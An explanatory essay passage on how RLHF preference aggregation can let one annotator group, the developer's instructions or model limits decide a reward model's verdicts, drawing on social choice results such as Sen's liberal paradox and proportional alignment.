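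In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that Bradley-Terry training can override a unanimous preference even when a weighted sum could follow it. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the published proof, but say that the result holds once the value is corrected.

A simplified version of the construction shows how this happens. Group A has 60% of the annotators and scores each response as its length plus twice its accuracy. Group B has the other 40% and prefers shorter responses. The table gives length and accuracy relative to response c. The developer trains on every comparison among responses a, b and c, but on none that include response d.

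| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to A | Value to B | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.54 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.03 |

In all three training comparisons, 60% of the labels favour the longer response. The best fit gives length a weight of 0.27 and accuracy a weight of 0, which spaces the three scores evenly. Both groups prefer d to c because d is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate, but the reward model scores d lower because it is shorter. Adding d to the training data wouldn't correct this if d were similar enough to c, because comparing two nearly identical responses has little effect on the fit.

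If A reversed all its preferences and the model were retrained, most labels would favour shorter responses, so d would score higher than c even though A would now prefer c. A therefore gets its way on all the training comparisons but is an inverse dictator on the new comparison between c and d, whatever B prefers.

Ge and colleagues also prove that this kind of training can contradict a majority even when the majority votes form a ranking that the reward model could express. A majority bloc may therefore lose comparisons that it would win under a pooled majority vote. Modifying the loss to follow majority preferences fixed this problem, but the model could still contradict preferences that all annotators share. They also designed a rule that avoids both problems, but it builds the ranking one position at a time instead of minimising a loss.

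A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that the learned reward can still contradict a preference all annotators share, even if it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They attribute this to disagreement among annotators, which limits how large the parameters can grow. Within that limit, comparisons that are common or between very different responses have the most influence on how training sets the parameters. When the comparisons in the data cover every direction evenly and are all between equally different responses, linear rewards match unanimous preferences again under suitable assumptions, but they can still contradict majority preferences.

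These theorems show that failures are possible but do not show that they are common in large reward models, which also learn their features during training. Nasipuri and colleagues measure how severe the restriction is on particular data. They add a separate correction to each response's weighted sum and calculate the smallest total correction that makes the scores follow unanimous and majority preferences. Only the weighted sum can score new responses, so they also developed a method that penalises the weighted sum's mistakes. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this method's scores contradicted unanimous and majority preferences 16.12% less often than those from ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

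A tester could apply the first calculation to one group's preferences alone. If no weighted sum can match those preferences without corrections, that group can't be a dictator for this kind of model, however many labels it supplies.

### Instructions that shape the labels

Annotators usually judge responses by criteria the developer wrote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the developer's judgement to new cases, providing evidence about facts or community opinion, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, annotators try to answer as the developer would, so faithful labels repeat the developer's preferences thousands of times.

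Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers acknowledged that they were partly aligning the model with themselves because they had written the labelling instructions. They also used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement when selecting annotators.

Label-flip retraining can't detect control through the developer's instructions. Suppose the developer tells annotators to prefer refusals to medical advice. The developer's own staff supply most of the labels and follow this rule exactly, while crowdworkers often ignore it. Reversing the staff's labels would reverse the model's verdicts, so the staff would pass every test for a dictator group. But they are only following the developer's rule, and would have given the opposite labels if the developer had written the opposite rule.

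To find out whether the instructions decide the model's behaviour, the tester has to collect labels again under different instructions. The tester could randomly give each member of each group one of two versions, such as the developer's rule or a plain request to choose the response they prefer. If the rule raises support for refusals from about 40% to about 90% in every group, and the groups differ by only 5 points under either version, the instructions matter far more than the choice of annotators. Annotators followed different instructions for the two halves of HH-RLHF, and the resulting reward models judged jailbreaks very differently, which suggests how large the effect can be.

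The wording of a plain question also affects the labels. Coyne contrasts asking whether an output is offensive with asking whether most people would find it offensive. The second question records a guess about the majority, so members of a minority may label against their own preference. Ghafouri and colleagues emphasise that people sometimes form their preferences on the spot from cues in the question, so no wording is completely neutral.

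### Checking for an imposed outcome

Reversing one group's labels at a time isn't enough to show that an outcome is imposed, because two groups together might still change it. A quicker first check unites all the groups against the current outcome:

1. Record which response in each test comparison the model currently ranks lower.
2. Retrain with every group's labels favouring the lower-ranked response in each training comparison.
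3. Confirm that the new model has learned these labels, then see which test verdicts stayed the same.
4. Retrain on a few other profiles to check those verdicts, including one that reverses all the original labels.

The reward model and the policy may rank different responses lower, so each needs its own version of the check. If extra support never makes a response lose, the first retraining is enough, because a response that loses with everyone's support will lose in every profile. The fourth step is for cases like response d, which loses when both groups prefer it but wins when group A switches its preference.

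The pattern of changes helps to identify what decides the outcome.

| What decides | Reward model's verdict with all labels against it | Policy's verdict with all labels against it | What else to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' preferences | Changes | Changes | The groups' labels, one group at a time |
| Base model, through the policy | Changes | Stays | β or the base model |
| Base model, through the reward model | Stays | Usually stays | The base model or the number of labels |
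| Limited features | Stays | Usually stays | The features or the mix of comparisons |
| Developer's instructions | Changes | Changes | The instructions, with new labels |

A verdict that holds after 10,000 opposing labels might change after 100,000, so the tester should state how many labels the check used. Testing only pairs of responses can also miss a limit on whole rankings. In the example with a single feature for length, labels can reverse the order of any two responses, but the medium-length response never ranks first. To detect this, the tester has to train on a profile in which every group ranks that response first.

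A group that agrees with an imposed outcome is merely lucky, but the agreement can inflate its disagreement win rate. Suppose group A, one of three equal groups, wins 152 of 200 contested comparisons, or 76%. The check shows that 80 of the outcomes are imposed, and A happens to agree with 72 of them. A wins 80 of the other 120, or 67%, which is what majority rule would give it if the groups' preferences were independent. If A had instead decided all 120, whatever the other groups preferred, it would be a dictator group over the comparisons that annotators can influence, but not over the whole set, because it couldn't change the 80 imposed outcomes.

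## When a deciding group is a fault

Whether it is a fault for one annotator group to decide a model's behaviour depends on why the developer consulted annotators. Few patients would object if a hospital chatbot followed the hospital's doctors on drug doses, but many would object if the same doctors decided its answers about abortion law.

### What annotators are for

Coyne's three roles for annotators give a developer different reasons to follow a label. Under the extension model, annotators stand in for the developer, so the developer may overrule any label it disagrees with. Under the evidence model, a label is a reason to believe something, for example that a dose is too high or that most people would find a joke offensive. Under the authority model, a label is a reason to act, whether or not it is correct, because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature,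 whose authority comes from random or representative selection and from the developer's consent.

The recruitment advice in the table is Coyne's. The other columns work out what it implies for a deciding group.

| Model | Whom to recruit | One group may decide if | It is a fault if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who answer as the developer would | It reproduces the developer's judgement best | It departs from that judgement |
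| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | It is more reliable than the others combined | The others know something it doesn't |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | It reports everyone's opinions accurately | The model reflects only its own opinions |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | It has a fair claim to prevail, for example as a majority | Its control comes from skewed recruitment, or the same people always lose |

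Coyne argues that extension and authority can't be combined. If a developer removes annotators who disagree with its staff, the remaining annotators no longer represent the public. If the developer still presents the result as the public's choice, it shifts responsibility for behaviour it controlled, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". In that case, the deciding group might be acceptable under the extension model, but the developer's account of it would be false.

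### Doctors, a regional majority and self-description

Coyne recommends the evidence model for factual accuracy, such as in medication doses. Under this model, a dictatorship can be the most accurate rule. If annotators make independent mistakes and both answers are equally likely at the outset, the best weight for an annotator who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A doctor who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a layperson who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. The doctor should therefore outweigh four laypeople who all give the other answer, but not five. Several doctors should get less than the sum of their weights if they learned the same mistakes from the same textbook.

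This argument covers only the facts. How bluntly to tell a patient about a poor prognosis is partly a question of values, on which doctors have no special claim to accuracy. Coyne advises developers to split annotation into separate dimensions and collect each in the way that suits it. Doctors could then decide which dose is correct, while patients help decide which wording they prefer. A tester can check whether the doctors' influence is limited to the facts by using pairs of medical answers that differ only in tone.

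Political answers call for a different model, the authority model. It would apply to the earlier example, in which 60 northern annotators outvote 40 southerners on every dispute, if the disputes were about politics. Coyne recommends it for deciding whether a trained model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. He does so even though the question has a factual answer, because refusing to give that answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

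The north's claim to decide then depends on its share of the population, not its share of the annotator pool. If northerners are 60% of annotators but 45% of the population, they decide because of how the annotators were recruited. Even in a representative pool, their claim is weaker than it looks. Coyne treats majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements, particularly when people vote on many issues and the losers have other chances to win. The southerners never win, so they don't have this reason to accept defeat. Coyne calls it "majoritarian collapse" when a minority's preferences are not considered though ethics requires it, and suggests that this can happen when developers treat dissent as noise.

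Cases about how a group describes itself are harder to classify. Suppose two articles about deaf people differ only in that one presents deafness as a disability and the other presents it as membership of a linguistic minority. Coyne would settle what is offensive by evidence of what the community thinks, but if the community is the whole population, hearing people will outvote deaf people. One argument for letting deaf annotators decide is that people often notice harms to themselves that outsiders miss. Another is that the matter is theirs to decide, however well informed everyone else is.

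### Deciding one's own matters

Sen (1970) stated this second kind of claim exactly in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. He started from the objection that majority decision is illiberal. On this view, if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer them white. His condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options.

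This condition rules out a dictator, a single group that has the final say on everything. Every group can still have the final say on its own matters. If two groups each decide one pair, for example, neither is a dictator, because each loses on the other's pair whenever they disagree about it.

Sen also proved that no rule can satisfy minimal liberalism for every profile and always follow unanimous preferences. In his example, Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like Lewd to read it. The two rights and the one shared preference give:

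1. Lewd decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Prude decides between nobody reading it and reading it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", which completes a cycle.

Mishra applies the theorem to RLHF and points out that it doesn't require IIA. Preference training therefore can't avoid it the way it avoids Arrow's theorem. However, Mishra's example, about statements on a political party, doesn't produce a conflict, because one of the two annotators ranks the statements in an order that respects the rights Mishra describes and the only preference the annotators share.

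*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) extends the result to groups and to expertise. In its example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The emissions experts believe that emissions exceed the threshold but that this wouldn't cause warming. The warming experts believe that exceeding the threshold would cause warming but that emissions are below it. Everyone concludes that there will be no warming, yet the judgements each half makes within its own expertise together imply that there will be.

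Dietrich and List prove that the conflict disappears if the matters assigned to different groups are disconnected. Comparisons on separate prompts would qualify if training could set the scores for each prompt independently. In a real reward model, shared features can reconnect them. Suppose doctors decide the medical comparisons, programmers decide the coding ones, and the reward model has one weight for warnings and one for technical detail:

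| Answer | Value to doctors | Value to programmers | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | +1 | −2 | Positive, from medical prompts |
| With technical detail | −2 | +1 | Positive, from coding prompts |
| With both | −1 | −1 | Positive, as the sum of the two |

On a prompt about cooking, both groups would prefer an answer with neither feature, but the model gives a higher score to the answer with both. Giving each group control of its own topic has overridden a preference they share.

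The conflict also disappears if at least one participant has no opinion about the others' own matters, or defers to the others on them. Otherwise, the developer has to limit some group's control or sometimes override a unanimous preference. For expert groups, Dietrich and List base this choice on which option is more often right. For groups with a right to decide their own affairs, the choice depends on how much that right matters compared with following a unanimous preference.

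Sen's argument only partly fits the articles about deaf people. *Single-crossing dominance (2019)* observes that his idea of liberalism suits personal matters, such as wallpaper colour, but not every shared decision. Hearing people also read what a model writes about deafness, and may act on it. Deaf people have the strongest claim to decide the words used about them, and a weaker claim to decide statements that affect others, such as who should qualify for a public benefit.

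A group can also overrule its own members. *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems (2019)* discusses the "strong liberal" rule, under which a person belongs to a group if and only if they say they do. This rule could determine whose labels count as deaf people's labels, but not what the model should write when deaf people disagree about how to describe deafness.

### When a few groups share control

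A model can pass the test for a dictator and still ignore most groups. Mishra's example of two annotators who share all the power extends to any fixed coalition. Suppose a model follows the majority of groups A, B and C and ignores D and E. None of the five is a dictator, but D and E have a Banzhaf index of 0, like the three powerless members in Nassau County.

To reveal the problem, the tester has to show that D and E never make a difference. Treating A, B and C as one group wouldn't show this, because any three of five equal groups also win under majority rule when they agree. If extra support never makes a response lose, the tester needs eight trainings instead of 32, one for each combination of A's, B's and C's preferences, with D and E both opposing the majority of those three each time. If that majority always wins, D and E have no influence.

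A stronger standard is equal treatment, which social choice theorists call anonymity. As Conitzer and colleagues define it, the result must stay the same if two voters swap ballots. This excludes dictators, fixed coalitions of annotators, and any rule that gives some people's votes more weight. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers might want to depart from equal treatment, for example to give experienced evaluators more influence.

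Treating annotators equally doesn't protect a minority group. Training on pooled labels satisfies anonymity if every annotator judges every comparison, but a majority bloc can still win every dispute, as in the north-south example.

### Policies in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a standard that does protect minorities. For a given prompt, let w_k be the share of the population that likes response y_k best, and π(y_k) the probability that the policy gives it. Their first condition, population-proportional alignment, is

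π(y_k)/w_k ≥ α for every response that someone likes best,

where α is above 0 and at most 1 and may depend on the population's preferences. At α = 1, a response that 40% of people like best appears 40% of the time. A score of 0 means that some group's favourite never appears.

Their second condition, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The probability of its favourite response can't exceed γ₁w_k + γ₂, where w_k is the group's share of the population, γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it is the whole population.

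Random dictatorship meets both conditions perfectly, but a developer can't always reproduce it from pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. The annotators split 50–50 on every pair. They would also split 50–50 on every pair if half ranked the responses B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then A would be nobody's favourite and B would be the favourite of half. A developer who keeps each annotator's full ranking can tell these populations apart.

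Kim and colleagues work around this by calculating, for each response, the largest share of annotators who could rank it first. This share, u_i, equals the lowest share that prefers the response in any pairwise comparison. The policy then gives each response a probability of u_i divided by the sum of all the u's. In the first such example above, where 60% of annotators rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. The policy therefore gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the sizes of the two groups. Majority rule would always choose A, and the Borda rule would always choose B.

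Under this method, a group with share w can raise its favourite to at most (1 + w)/2 by misreporting, or 70% for a group with a 40% share. Random dictatorship gives a much stronger guarantee, limiting the same group to 40%.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's film rankings and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The standard method in the table is RLHF without a KL penalty for films and direct preference optimisation for the language model. The win rate is how often people prefer the policy's choice to a random film or to the original model's response.

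| Test | Proportional method: win rate | Proportional method: α | Standard method: win rate | Standard method: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60% | 0.49 | 78% | 0 |
| Favourite colours | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Writing style | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

The proportional method improved α in every test, but it sharply lowered the win rate on films and colours. Even with this method, the worst-served group in the colour test got only 9% of its proportional share. The language-model tests used simulated preferences, and GPT-4.1 classified the responses in the expertise and style tests. Kim and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence and say that measuring proportionality in language models is still an open problem. Their definition also counts only first choices, so a response that everyone ranks second gets no share.

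Testing for proportionality, like testing for a random dictatorship, requires recording how often the policy gives each answer, not just which answer is more frequent.

### Majority rule against proportionality

The two standards are incompatible. If 51% of people prefer y, majority rule always gives y, so the other 49% never get the response they prefer and α is 0. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee proportionality and always choose a response that beats every other in a majority vote. They offer a setting that moves gradually from one standard to the other.

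Majority rule is easiest to defend on questions of fact. If 101 annotators are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, while a proportional policy, which gives each answer as often as annotators choose it, would be right only about 60% of the time. Proportionality is also dangerous where a small minority wants harmful answers, since a response that 3% of people like best would appear 3% of the time. In a 60–40 dispute over taste, majority rule satisfies 60% of people, whereas a proportional policy satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

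The reply is that average win rates don't show who loses. If different people make up the 40% each time, everyone wins 60% of disputes under majority rule and 52% under proportionality, so everyone has reason to prefer majority rule. If the same 40 southerners are always in the minority, they win nothing under majority rule and 40% under proportionality. A developer can tell which case applies by checking each annotator's win rate. Kim and colleagues add that majority rule is fragile when opinion is nearly even, because a tiny shift in opinion can move a response from never appearing to always appearing.

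A proportional policy still gives two people different answers to the same question by chance. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing several responses that together represent the voters and combining them into one answer. They also consider building separate models for different groups, but warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that a national government may need a single system. A combined answer would partly reflect southerners' preferences in every political reply, but it wouldn't help when the dispute is over whether the model should answer at all.
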